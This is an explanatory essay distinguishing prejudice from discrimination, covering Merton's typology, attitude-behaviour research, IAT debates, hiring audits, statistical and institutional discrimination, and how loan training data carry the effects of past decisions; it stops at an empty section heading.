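# Prejudice, Discrimination and the Data That Machines Learn From

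## What prejudice, discrimination and training data are

Prejudice is an attitude, usually unfavourable, towards people because of the group they belong to. Discrimination is unequal treatment of people according to their group. People often confuse the two in everyday speech, but social scientists have distinguished them since the middle of the twentieth century because either can exist without the other. The distinction now also matters because banks, employers, hospitals and courts use computer programs that learn from records of past decisions. Those records show what people and organisations did, and they reflect attitudes only where somebody acted on them or wrote them down.

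### Attitudes, beliefs and acts

The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the best-known definition of prejudice in 1954: "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". The antipathy is a feeling of dislike, and the generalisation is a belief about what members of a group are like, usually called a stereotype. Someone who thinks that old people are forgetful holds a stereotype. By Allport's definition, they are prejudiced if they also dislike old people because of that belief, and the belief is both mistaken and hard to change.

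Later writers usually kept dislike in their definitions of prejudice but were less likely to keep the other elements. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some*, collected 24 definitions of prejudice, dating from 1939 to 2012, from published research and from the social psychology textbooks on their own bookshelves. Eighteen tie prejudice to a negative attitude or evaluation. Four allow the attitude to be positive or negative, and the remaining two mention an emotional reaction without saying which kind. Only two of the 24 include discrimination.

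Two psychologists' bookshelves are not a random sample, and the pair were arguing that favouritism towards one's own group now produces more discrimination in the United States than hostility towards other groups does. But they print all 24 definitions, so anybody can check the count. Of the two exceptions, Brown's definition, from 1995, does count "the display of hostile or discriminatory behaviour" as a form of prejudice, but Myers's, from the same year, mentions only "a predisposition to discriminatory action", which is still a state of mind. The oldest definition on the list, from Dollard and colleagues in 1939, is arguably a better exception than Myers's because it calls race prejudice "a form of aggression".

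The 24 definitions differ more seriously on whether a prejudice has to be mistaken. Allport thought it did. Stephan and Stephan, in 1993, required only a negative evaluation of a social group, while Brigham, in 1991, defined prejudice as a negative attitude that an observer considers unjustified. A lender who dislikes a group because of an accurate average is therefore prejudiced by Stephan and Stephan's definition but not by Allport's, and by Brigham's the answer depends on the observer. The definitions also differ on whether prejudice requires a general dislike of a group. Eagly and Diekman, in 2005, defined it as devaluing members of a group in particular roles, compared with equivalent people from other groups. This would cover a hospital manager who thinks highly of women as nurses but undervalues them as surgeons.

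*The Sociology of Discrimination* (Pager and Shepherd, 2008) defines racial discrimination by behaviour, as unequal treatment of persons or groups on the basis of their race or ethnicity. It separates discrimination from prejudice (attitudes), stereotypes (beliefs) and racism (an ideology). Any of these may lead to discrimination, but the definition does not presume a single cause. An employer discriminates if they turn away a black applicant because they dislike the applicant, because they expect the applicant to be unreliable, or because they have no opinion of the applicant but worry about the customers. Pager and Shepherd also count rules that treat everybody alike but still favour one group, which US lawyers call disparate impact, though people dispute whether this is discrimination.

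*The Main Types and Causes of Discrimination*, a United Nations memorandum from 1949, describes discrimination as action that denies people an equality of treatment "which they may wish". Different treatment that people want therefore falls outside the definition. For example, a separate school that teaches a minority in its own language does not discriminate if the parents want such a school, but a school that turns a child away because of the child's mother tongue does.

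### Merton's four types

If attitudes and acts can vary independently, four combinations are possible. The sociologist Robert Merton set them out in a 1949 essay, "Discrimination and the American Creed", reprinted in *Sociological Ambivalence and Other Essays* (Merton, 1976). By the creed he meant the principle that everybody has a right to equal access to justice, freedom and opportunity, whatever their race, religion or origin. He classified people by whether they believe in the creed and whether they act in line with it.

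Merton supplied cases for the two mixed types. The case of the confirmed bigot comes from *Prejudice and discrimination* (Sithole, 2025), a reference article on Merton's scheme. The employer in the first cell is hypothetical, because Merton described such people only in general terms.

| | Does not discriminate | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Unprejudiced | The "all-weather liberal": an employer who hires black applicants, and goes on hiring them when customers complain | The "fair-weather liberal": an employer with nothing against Jewish or black workers who refuses to hire them because "it might hurt business" |
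| Prejudiced | The "fair-weather illiberal": an employer who would rather not hire minority workers but does, for fear of a Fair Employment Practice Commission | The "all-weather illiberal": a Southern Baptist leader who in 1932 refused to sit at a banquet table because a black person was present |

Merton wanted the table to help choose remedies, because two towns with the same amount of discrimination may need quite different ones. The fair-weather liberal feels guilty, and Merton thought that regular company with people who live by the creed might be enough to get such a person to stop discriminating. The fair-weather illiberal feels no guilt and behaves well only under pressure, so the remedy is an enforced law. Merton admitted that all this was conjecture. The table shows that the four combinations are possible, but he had no figures for how many people belong in each cell, and his charts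 comparing a town in the Deep South with one in New England were hypothetical.

It does, however, show how little one can infer about prejudice from conduct alone. If the Baptist leader ran a firm, the result could be any of four kinds of employer. The fair-weather liberal and the bigot would leave personnel files with the same pattern of rejected minority applicants, while the files of the reluctant conformist and the all-weather liberal would show no such pattern. Someone who had only the files could tell which employers discriminated but not which were prejudiced.

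Each cell of the table describes a person who makes a choice, but much unequal treatment comes from rules that nobody chooses afresh. Suppose a bank decided decades ago to write no mortgages below a certain sum, because small loans earn too little, and most houses in the city's black neighbourhoods sell for less than that. A clerk who believes firmly in the creed and applies the rule today doesn't fit well in any cell, because the clerk's beliefs make no difference to who gets a mortgage. This is an example of institutional discrimination, meaning disadvantage that the rules of an organisation or state produce. Its distinguishing feature, according to Small and Pager (2020) in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, is that it may not matter whether anybody now decides to discriminate.

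Sithole credits Merton with widening the idea of discrimination to include institutional and unintentional kinds. That seems generous. Merton writes a lot about institutions in his essay, but he treats them mainly as surroundings that reward or punish individuals for discriminating, and individuals still do the discriminating in his account.

### One loan file

Training data are the recorded examples that a program learns from. Lending is a convenient case because the records are simple. The table below shows one past borrower's entries in an invented bank file. The right-hand column lists some of the people whose earlier decisions produced each entry.

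| Entry | What it is | Whose decisions lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Income: $41,000 | Feature | The employers who hired her, set her pay, and promoted her or did not |
| Time in present job: 3 years | Feature | The employer who took her on, and any who earlier turned her down or let her go |
| Credit history: two accounts, one late payment | Feature | The lenders who gave her accounts or refused them, and the one that reported the late payment |
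| Savings: $2,500 | Feature | Her own, and those of relatives who had money to pass on or had none |
| Postcode | Feature, and a proxy for race | Landlords, sellers, estate agents and mortgage lenders |
| Race: black | Protected attribute | Whoever drew up the list of categories, and whoever ticked the box |
| Loan repaid: yes | Label | The loan officer who approved her, whoever set the interest rate, and the borrower herself |

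The features are the recorded characteristics that the bank gives to the model, and the label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. *Classification*, a textbook chapter that also uses loan repayment as an example, writes each borrower as a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* stands for all the features and *y* for the label, say 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes in many such pairs and returns a rule, called the model, for guessing *y* from *x*.

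Least squares, one of the simplest procedures, picks the scoring rule *r* that minimizes the sum of (*r*(*x*) − *y*)², the squared gap between score and recorded outcome, over all past borrowers. With unlimited data, the best possible score for an applicant is the share of people with exactly the same entries who repaid: if 200 past borrowers matched her on every feature and 170 repaid, the score is 0.85. Real files never contain 200 exact matches, so the algorithm has to estimate the share from similar borrowers. The bank then chooses a threshold and lends to everybody above it. A threshold of one half gives the fewest mistakes, but a bank that loses more on a bad loan than it gives up by refusing a good one will set a higher threshold.

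The formula measures success against the recorded *y*, and contains no term for how *x* or *y* came to be what they are.

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth among those that US law recognises. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for something else, and the file contains two sorts. The postcode can stand in for race whether or not the bank intends it to. Teaching slides from the University of Washington give the example of some cities where the two are strongly correlated. *Classification* warns against dividing a file into neutral and sensitive features, because enough features that each look neutral will together often predict a person's group quite well. The bank chose the other proxy, the repayment entry, on purpose. It wants to know whether an applicant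 is creditworthy, but creditworthiness is a construct, something the decision is supposed to depend on but nobody can observe directly, so the bank uses a record of payments as the nearest thing available.

The right-hand column of the table may look like a truism, as of course people's incomes depend on their employers. But it matters once some of those earlier decisions were discriminatory. Pager and Shepherd raise the point as a problem for researchers who want to measure discrimination in lending. The standard method compares black and white applicants with the same assets and the same credit history, and attributes whatever gap remains to discrimination. Yet the assets and the credit history may themselves be partly by-products of discrimination, in which case the method removes some of what it is supposed to find. They say the same of work experience, if employers have shut minority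 workers out of the jobs in which people build up a steady record. A bank that puts these columns into a model is in the same position as the researchers, whether or not it has any interest in measuring discrimination. (Economists call the resulting disparity systemic discrimination, when unfair decisions elsewhere have altered the qualifications that a later decision-maker judges.)

The postcode has the longest history of any entry in the file. In the late 1930s a US federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew colour-coded maps that graded neighbourhoods by the risk of lending there. According to *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* (2024), the accompanying forms described the presence of racial and ethnic minorities as "detrimental". *Contemporary Echoes of Segregationist Policy* combines the archival records with recent mortgage outcomes and finds that twenty-first-century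 borrowers were at a severe disadvantage in neighbourhoods the agency's appraisers had redlined, or marked as the worst risks. Scholars dispute how far the maps influenced lending rather than recording what lenders already thought. Either way, judgements about race affected the standing of the address long before this borrower moved in.

Even the label "Loan repaid: yes" exists only because a loan officer approved the loan. If the officer refused an applicant, the bank has no repayment entry for that person, so it cannot tell from its own file whether the refusal was a mistake. The loan's terms also affect the label, since a borrower who pays a higher interest rate has more to repay and more chances to fall behind.

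The entries can still be accurate. She does earn $41,000, and her employer may have set her pay fairly, by the same scale as everyone else's. But an employer who paid her less because she is black would have left the same kind of number in the bank's file, which doesn't record the reason for her pay.

A model learns from incomes, addresses and repayments, which are results of what people did, and prejudice was only one of their possible reasons. Merton's fair-weather liberal, who turned black applicants away to keep the customers happy, lowered their recorded incomes just as the bigot did, and the clerk with the minimum loan size kept mortgages out of their credit histories without wishing anybody ill. So the warning by Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, that imperfect data can let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers" is too narrow if taken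 strictly.

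## How well prejudiced attitudes predict discriminatory acts

Researchers have been comparing prejudiced attitudes with discriminatory acts since the 1930s, and they usually find a weak positive relationship. A survey of a firm's recruiters may therefore not predict its hiring well. Researchers still disagree about whether attitudes matter so little or the measurements are bad.

### LaPiere's tour

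The comic strip *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017) retells a trip that the sociologist Richard LaPiere began in 1931, travelling across the United States with two Chinese students. Open hostility to Asians was common, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the students away often. Only one of 251 did. Six months later he wrote to all of them, asking if they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

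LaPiere published these results in 1934, and they have obvious flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk. LaPiere asked in his letter about a whole "race", but the clerk met a particular couple who spoke good English and often had a white professor with them. About half the establishments never replied.

LaPiere's results also cannot show whether the more prejudiced proprietors discriminated more, because that comparison requires some proprietors to refuse and others to accept, and practically all of them accepted. He found a large gap between the overall levels of stated and actual refusal, which is different from a low correlation between the two.

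Dockery and Bedeian argue in *Attitudes versus actions* (1989) that most later writers also misread LaPiere. He thought of an attitude as a tendency to act, so he took the clerks' behaviour as the better guide to their attitudes and blamed the questionnaire for failing to measure them. His warning about questionnaires is fair, but if an attitude is a tendency to act, attitudes and acts can hardly differ, and there is little point in asking how well one predicts the other. Most psychologists since have treated attitudes as feelings or evaluations, which leaves that question open.

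### How large the correlation is

Later researchers measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people and calculated a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 such studies, on attitudes of all kinds, and found a mean *r* of .38. Squaring this gives about .14, so attitudes accounted for roughly 14% of the variance in behaviour. Predicting each person's behaviour from their attitude, using the best straight line, would therefore give a mean squared error about 14% smaller than guessing the average for everyone.

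If both measures follow a bell curve, an *r* of .38 means that about 62 of every 100 people in the top half for attitude are also in the top half for behaviour. If the two were unrelated, the number would be 50.

A larger meta-analysis, *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), covers 797 studies and gives a similar average correlation, .41, for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure.

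Prejudice predicts behaviour less well than attitudes in general do. Kraus's estimate of the correlation in studies of prejudice was only .24. Schütz and Six also reported a positive but modest link in a 1996 meta-analysis, and *Legitimating racial discrimination* (Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken, 2008) combined 57 studies of racial attitudes and found a correlation of .26. In that analysis, feelings such as dislike (Allport's "antipathy") were twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs (his "generalisation") were. Beliefs were related only to the discrimination that people reported of themselves, not to what researchers saw them do. This may be because people cite beliefs to justify what they have done or would do.

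The relationship also depends on which group is the target. *Isms and schisms* (Jones, Sabat and colleagues, 2017) compared racism, sexism and ageism as predictors of discrimination at work. Racism predicted discrimination, but sexism did not. Ageism predicted whom people selected and whether they opposed policies that support older workers, but not how they rated older workers' performance. Prejudice also predicted the treatment of real people better than the treatment of hypothetical ones, which suggests that the relationship is not just a product of questionnaires. However, the paper counts opposition to diversity policies as discrimination. Somebody can oppose such a policy without treating anyone unequally, so I would put less weight on that part of the result.

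A low *r* means only that differences between people's measured attitudes are a poor guide to differences between their acts. None of these correlations measures how much discrimination there is. If every employer in a town disliked a minority to the same degree and turned its members away, there would be no differences to correlate, even though prejudice might be causing all of the discrimination.

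### The Implicit Association Test

People may hide their prejudices from a researcher, or not know about them, so psychologists developed indirect measures. The most widely used is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, young faces and good words share one key, while old faces and bad words share the other. The next round pairs young faces with bad words and old faces with good words. If a person is slower in the second round, the test scores them as associating good things more strongly with youth than with old age. A race version uses black and white faces.

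The test became famous partly because of a 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald, its main inventor, and three colleagues. They estimated that race IATs correlated at .24 with discriminatory behaviour and judgements, about twice the figure for self-reports. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) repeated the analysis with more studies and found correlations of .14 for the IAT and .12 for self-reports. The IAT's highest correlation, .42, was with brain activity, which is not discrimination. Its correlation was .13 with people's judgements of others and .07 with small behaviours such as posture.

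Most of the disagreement is over which correlations to include. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, pointed out that Oswald and colleagues had included 33 correlations between race IATs and the treatment of white people, which averaged −.02. In most of these cases, the original researchers had not expected a relationship. When Greenwald and colleagues applied their own inclusion rules to Oswald's data, the overall correlation for race rose to .20. They accepted that both sets of rules were defensible.

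Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, then assembled a much larger collection of 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. The average correlation fell to about .10, and hostility to the test is an unlikely explanation because Greenwald and Banaji were on the team.

| Meta-analysis | What predicts the behaviour | Mean *r* | Share of variance | Of 100 people in the top half for attitude, number in the top half for behaviour |
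|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Attitudes of all kinds | .38 | 14% | 62 |
| Kraus | Self-reported prejudice | .24 | 6% | 58 |
| Talaska and colleagues | Racial attitudes | .26 | 7% | 58 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Self-reported racial and ethnic bias | .12 | 1% | 54 |
| Oswald and colleagues | IAT | .14 | 2% | 54 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Self-reported attitudes to groups | .15 | 2% | 55 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | IAT | about .10 | 1% | 53 |

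(The last column assumes bell curves, as before.)

Kurdi and colleagues think the average correlation is the wrong figure to focus on because the studies vary so much. They expect 90% of true correlations to lie between −.14 and .32. The mean was .37 in the 13 cases with the best features, such as a standard IAT, a close match between test and behaviour, and a comparison between the treatment of two groups, and .02 where those features were missing. They had also deliberately kept some unpromising studies, including one that tried to predict smoking from racial bias. This is a reasonable defence, but it rests on only 13 cases, and the team identified the favourable features from the same collection of studies. It would be more convincing if new studies, planned in advance to have those features, also found correlations near .37.

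The median sample in the old studies was 40 people, which is enough to detect a correlation of .43 reliably but not one of .10. Kurdi and colleagues say that many of these studies "should never have been undertaken".

The other defence is that small correlations matter when they affect many people, or the same person many times. Greenwald and colleagues are right in principle. If bias lowers an applicant's chance of a reply by two percentage points on each application, they lose about two replies in every hundred applications. But a correlation alone doesn't show how many replies are lost, so someone still has to measure that. Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the societal significance of such effects is unknown, and that IAT scores are not good predictors of discrimination on anybody's analysis. The data support the second point,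 and I wouldn't use an IAT score to decide which of two recruiters is more likely to discriminate.

### Biased places or biased people

The psychologist Keith Payne and two colleagues have suggested that researchers have misapplied the IAT. In their "bias of crowds" model, a score mostly reflects a person's situation, including the inequalities and images around them, rather than a lasting trait. That would explain why one person's score changes a good deal between tests while the average for a city or state hardly changes.

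Payne's slides for the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, report that average implicit bias today correlates with the proportion of the population that was enslaved in 1860, at .37 across counties and .64 across states. Present-day poverty, segregation and limited social mobility explain part of the link. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* (Galvan and Payne, 2024) uses the model to explain why discrimination against black Americans persists even though openly prejudiced attitudes have declined since the 1960s.

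Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, offer a more mundane explanation, that the test is noisy. Suppose each score is a person's lasting bias plus random error. Averaging the scores of 1,000 people shrinks the random error by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so real differences between places become visible even if individual scores are unreliable. Connor and Evers used real and simulated data to show that measurement noise can produce each of the puzzles that Payne's group set out to solve.

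In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) replied that Connor and Evers had described the same model in other words. I don't think this is quite right, because the two accounts make different predictions about individuals. If Connor and Evers are correct, averaging one person's test scores from many days and settings should reveal a stable bias that differs from their neighbours'. If scores only reflect situations, the average should mostly depend on where the person has been.

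A correlation across states doesn't show how well the IAT predicts what one resident will do. It may not even be a reason to prefer the IAT for studying places. Inzlicht's *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle* describes recent work in which well-designed self-reports matched or outperformed implicit measures, including at detecting prejudice in whole communities.

### What employers said and what they did

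Most of these studies measured behaviour in a laboratory. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian had the unusual advantage of knowing how employers had treated job applicants.

Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee. The men in each pair had similar credentials and were either both white or both black, and she randomly assigned one of them to report a criminal record. Her team later surveyed the same employers and described a 23-year-old named Chad, of the same race as the men who had applied, who had just served 12 months for a drug felony. Among the employers who took part, 62% said they were somewhat or very likely to hire him, but only 17% of the white applicants with a record and 5% of the black ones had received a callback. In their 2005 article, Pager and Quillian reported that employers who said they would hire Chad were no more likely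 to have called back than those who said they wouldn't (rank correlation .012).

Other sociologists have cited this as proof that surveys cannot predict what people will do. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, argue that the study was too small to prove it. Only 156 employers had usable answers in both parts, and they made 11 callbacks to applicants with a record. Of these employers, 96 had said they were willing to hire Chad and 60 had not. If willingness made no difference, about seven of the callbacks should have come from the first group and four from the second, so two or three callbacks either way would change the conclusion.

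Brauer and colleagues calculated the study's power, meaning the chance that it would detect a relationship that really exists. Researchers usually want at least 80%. For a strong relationship between what employers said and what they did, the power was between 22% and 66%, depending on how the survey answers were grouped. For a moderate one, it was at most 28%. They then estimated the probability that employers who said they were more willing to hire really were more likely to call. It was 52% with Pager and Quillian's grouping and between 76% and 81% with three other groupings.

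So the study did not establish that employers' answers are worthless, although some people cite it as if it did. It also provides little support for the opposite view. The same calculations put the probability of a strong relationship at no more than 16% under any grouping, although Brauer and colleagues warn against relying on such figures from so few callbacks.

The gap between 62% and 17% or 5% is too large to be explained by sample size, but the survey and the experiment did not measure quite the same thing. The survey asked employers about Chad alone, whereas every employer in the experiment had also heard from a similar man without a record. An employer could sincerely be willing to hire Chad and still prefer the man without a record.

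This mismatch is the reverse of the one LaPiere found. His hoteliers wrote that they would refuse people they had served, while the Milwaukee employers said they would hire a kind of applicant they had mostly ignored. The hoteliers had faced the couple in person, and turning someone away at the desk is more awkward than not returning a phone call.

### When attitudes do show in behaviour

Attitudes predict acts better when the question matches the act. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and acts by their target, action, context and time, and concluded from earlier research that strong relationships appear only when at least the target and the action correspond. The targets differed in LaPiere's study because his letter was about a race, while the clerk had dealt with two particular guests. A manager's answer to a question about "black people"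 will similarly be a poor guide to whether the manager promotes one black accountant in March. Kraus also found higher correlations when the attitude and the behaviour were equally specific.

In Kraus's data, people acted more consistently on attitudes they were sure of, that came to mind easily, or that they had formed through direct experience. Social pressure weakens the link between attitudes and actions, as one would expect from Merton's reluctant conformist, who hires minority workers for fear of the law.

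According to the theory of aversive racism, some prejudiced people may discriminate only when they have an excuse. The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the theory to describe white people who sincerely believe in equality but still have negative feelings about black people. These people do the right thing when it is clear what that is, but in less clear situations their feelings can influence the decision, because they can justify it to themselves on grounds other than race.

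Dovidio and Gaertner (2000) compared the prejudice that white students at a US university reported with their hiring recommendations. One group of students took part in the late 1980s and another about ten years later. They judged black and white candidates for a job as a peer counsellor, whose qualifications were strong, weak or mixed. The students recommended black and white candidates about equally often when the qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but recommended white candidates more often when they were mixed. The later group reported less prejudice than the earlier one but discriminated about as much in the mixed case. The candidates were imaginary and the students all came from one university, so the trend is weak evidence on its own.

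Studies of helping fit the theory reasonably well. Saucier, Miller and Doucet, in *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks*, combined 48 tests of whether people help black people less than white people. Overall the difference was tiny, 0.03 of a standard deviation, and not statistically significant. It was larger when helping took longer or carried more risk, because people then had a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with race.

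If the theory is right, prejudice would be hard to detect in records of past decisions. The discrimination would be concentrated among borderline applicants, whose files nearly always contain some other reason for rejection.

### Measuring the acts alone

Researchers can also study discrimination without measuring attitudes. In an audit study, they send employers matched applicants or applications that differ only in the group they signal, and count the replies. Because the researchers assign the signal at random, a difference in replies too large to be due to chance must come from how employers respond to the signal.

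The largest US example is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters. (They use "systemic" in the regulators' sense of a broad pattern at a company, not the economists' sense.) They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, covering up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, and in each pair one application had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name.

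Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and the black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for black applicants. The gap varied a lot between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected about one of those identifications to be wrong.

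Most earlier audits found larger gaps. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased than others, so their smaller figure does not show that discrimination has fallen. A 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian, Pager and two colleagues pooled the US experiments conducted since 1989 and found that white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between black and white applicants had not changed in 25 years, though there was modest evidence of a decline for Latinos. Openly prejudiced attitudes declined over much the same period, which makes it harder to justify using surveys of prejudice to track discrimination in hiring.

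*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US audits from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 applications, and found no statistically significant gender gap overall. But the result depended on the occupation. In jobs done mostly by women, white women received more callbacks than white men, but black women had no such advantage over black men. Kline and colleagues also found no average gap between men and women, but some of the companies they studied favoured men and others favoured women, and the gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did. An average of zero can therefore hide much discrimination in both directions. This may also be part of why Jones and colleagues found no link between sexism and discrimination at work, since a general score for sexism will not predict much if the same manager prefers men for one job and women for another.

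An audit cannot explain why an employer failed to reply. Kline and colleagues say that they measure disparate treatment "however motivated", and dislike, low expectations and worry about customers all produce the same missing phone call. One hint about motive is that the racial gap was larger in industries where the work involves dealing with people, as one would expect if employers were worried about their customers. Another is that the gap was much smaller at companies where the callbacks came from a few central phone numbers. But nobody measured the attitudes of the people making the calls, so those companies may have had less prejudiced recruiters, or equally prejudiced ones with less freedom to act on their prejudice.

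## Discrimination without prejudice, and whether the law counts it

An employer who ignores a black applicant may have nothing against black people. The employer may prefer people like themselves, worry about how customers will react, or use the applicant's name to guess how well they will work. Or a company rule may have removed the application before anybody read it. Courts in the United States and Europe generally count a decision as discrimination if race was a reason for it, whatever the employer felt. Courts have found neutral rules harder to judge, and in 2026 the US Justice Department announced that federal guidelines on such rules had been unconstitutional for decades.

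### Favouring one's own group

Greenwald and Pettigrew argue that favouritism causes more discrimination in the United States than hostility does. They reason that if people help members of their own group more than they help others, the others end up worse off even though nobody set out to harm them.

People develop such preferences very easily. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could give none to himself. Most boys favoured their own group. They often gave their group less than they could have if doing so put it further ahead of the other group, so kindness alone doesn't easily explain their choices.

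Outside the laboratory, favouritism often takes the form of extra effort. In *Blindspot* (2013), Mahzarin Banaji and Greenwald describe how Carla Kaplan went to hospital with a badly cut hand. The doctor was ready to stitch it as usual until a student volunteer recognised her as a Yale professor, and the hospital then called in a hand surgeon. A patient who got the usual stitches would not have known that anything better was available. The sociologist Nancy DiTomaso found something similar when she interviewed white Americans about their careers for *The American Non-Dilemma* (2013). They had got about 70% of their jobs with help from family and friends.

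Favouritism can produce a gap between groups even if every group favours its own members equally. Suppose that 90 of a city's 100 hiring managers are white and ten are black, and that every manager calls back 25% of applicants of their own race and 20% of other applicants. White applicants are then called back 24.5% of the time and black applicants 20.5%, because white managers control most of the jobs.

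It is harder to show that favouritism matters more than hostility. When a manager with one vacancy chooses a white candidate over a black one, the personnel file looks the same whether the manager favoured the first or was hostile to the second. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how the manager treats applicants whose race is unknown, and most audits don't include any. Greenwald and Pettigrew call their conclusion plausible, which seems about right.

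### Customers and custom

Merton's fair-weather liberal turned minority workers away because customers might object. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) explains why this can last. An employer who dislikes a group loses good workers, so a less prejudiced competitor can hire them and undercut the firm. But if the customers are prejudiced, an employer who gives in to them makes more money, and competition keeps the discrimination going. Custom can have the same effect. A restaurant owner in the segregated South who would gladly have served black diners could still expect to lose white ones by being the first in town to do it.

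Courts do not usually accept customers' preferences as an excuse. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Feryn, a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire Moroccan door fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. The court called his statement direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes the same view of customers' racial preferences in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that would narrow discrimination law considerably in other respects.

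### Statistical discrimination

In "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism" (1972), the economist Edmund Phelps showed how an employer could treat groups differently just by trying to guess each applicant's ability. Suppose that applicants take a test, and that each score *s* is the applicant's true ability plus random error. The employer also knows, or believes, that the average ability in the applicant's group is μ. If ability and error both follow bell curves, the employer's best estimate is

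E = (1 − γ)μ + γs

where γ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. With a perfect test γ is 1, and the employer can ignore the group. With a useless test γ is 0, and everyone gets the group's average.

An applicant might score 70 when the average for their group is 50. If γ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66. If γ is 0.5, it is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. The employer treats part of the applicant's 20-point lead over the average as luck, and a larger part when the test is less reliable.

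This can lead to unequal treatment if the employer believes the averages differ. With γ at 0.8, someone who scores 70 but comes from a group with a supposed average of 40 gets an estimate of 64 instead of 66. It can also happen when the averages are the same but the test is noisier for one group, perhaps because its designers tried it mostly on the other. The table compares two such groups, each with an average ability of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

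| | Test is reliable for the group (γ = 0.8) | Test is noisy for the group (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for someone who scores 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Estimate for someone who scores 30 | 34 | 40 |
| Average estimate for the group | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the group with an estimate of at least 60 | 13% | 8% |

The economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that a noisy test hurts a group's high scorers but helps its low scorers, so if employers pay everybody their estimated worth, the two groups earn the same on average. But most employers hire only some applicants. An employer who hires only people with estimates of at least 60 will hire 13% of one group and 8% of an equally able group.

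Phelps's employer is in a sense reasonable, since they make the best guess they can. The applicant can fairly answer that she scored 70 and is being marked down because of other people's scores. US law supports her. Los Angeles once made its female water and power employees pay about 15% more than men towards their pensions because women live longer on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that they do, but ruled the higher charge unlawful because the law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man.

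The employer's beliefs may also be wrong. Aislinn Bohren and colleagues argue in "Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination" (2019) that economists too often assume employers know the true averages. An employer with a mistaken μ will reject the same applicants as one who dislikes the group, so a researcher who assumes employers' beliefs are accurate may mistake the error for dislike.

### Institutional rules

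In all these cases, somebody considers an applicant's race or sex. Small and Pager want economists to also study institutional discrimination, which they regard as independent of both dislike and statistical guesswork. They describe an organisational and a legal form, and argue that both allow past discrimination to have effects today.

Hiring through staff networks is an example of the organisational form. Suppose a company once hired only white people and now fills its vacancies with friends its staff recommend. If 90% of those friends are white, 90% of the candidates will be too, however many black people live nearby. The current personnel manager may know nothing about the old policy and might be appalled by it.

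The idea became well known through *Black Power* (1967), by the activist Stokely Carmichael and the political scientist Charles Hamilton. They contrasted the bombing of a black church in Birmingham, Alabama, which killed children, with the bad housing, food and medical care that killed hundreds of black babies in the same city each year. They called the bombing individual racism and the infant deaths institutional racism. But they thought institutional racism still required prejudice, and wrote that it relies on "the active and pervasive operation of anti-black attitudes and practices".

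Later writers loosened that connection in different ways. In a 1996 article, the sociologist Fred Pincus distinguished individual, institutional and structural discrimination. He defined individual discrimination as a person's actions intended to harm a group, and institutional discrimination as an organisation's policies intended to do so. Structural discrimination, by his definition, comes from policies that are neutral in intent. A law that bars black children from a school is therefore institutional discrimination, while a bank's minimum loan size is structural. Small and Pager use "institutional" for both kinds.

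The term "institutional racism" became official in Britain in 1999, when Sir William Macpherson reported on the Metropolitan Police's failed investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. Macpherson defined it as an organisation's collective failure to give people a proper service because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping". This definition does not require intent, but all four causes are faults in how people think. It therefore fits a detective's assumption that a black witness is a suspect much better than it fits a lender's minimum loan size.

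### The charge of stretching the word

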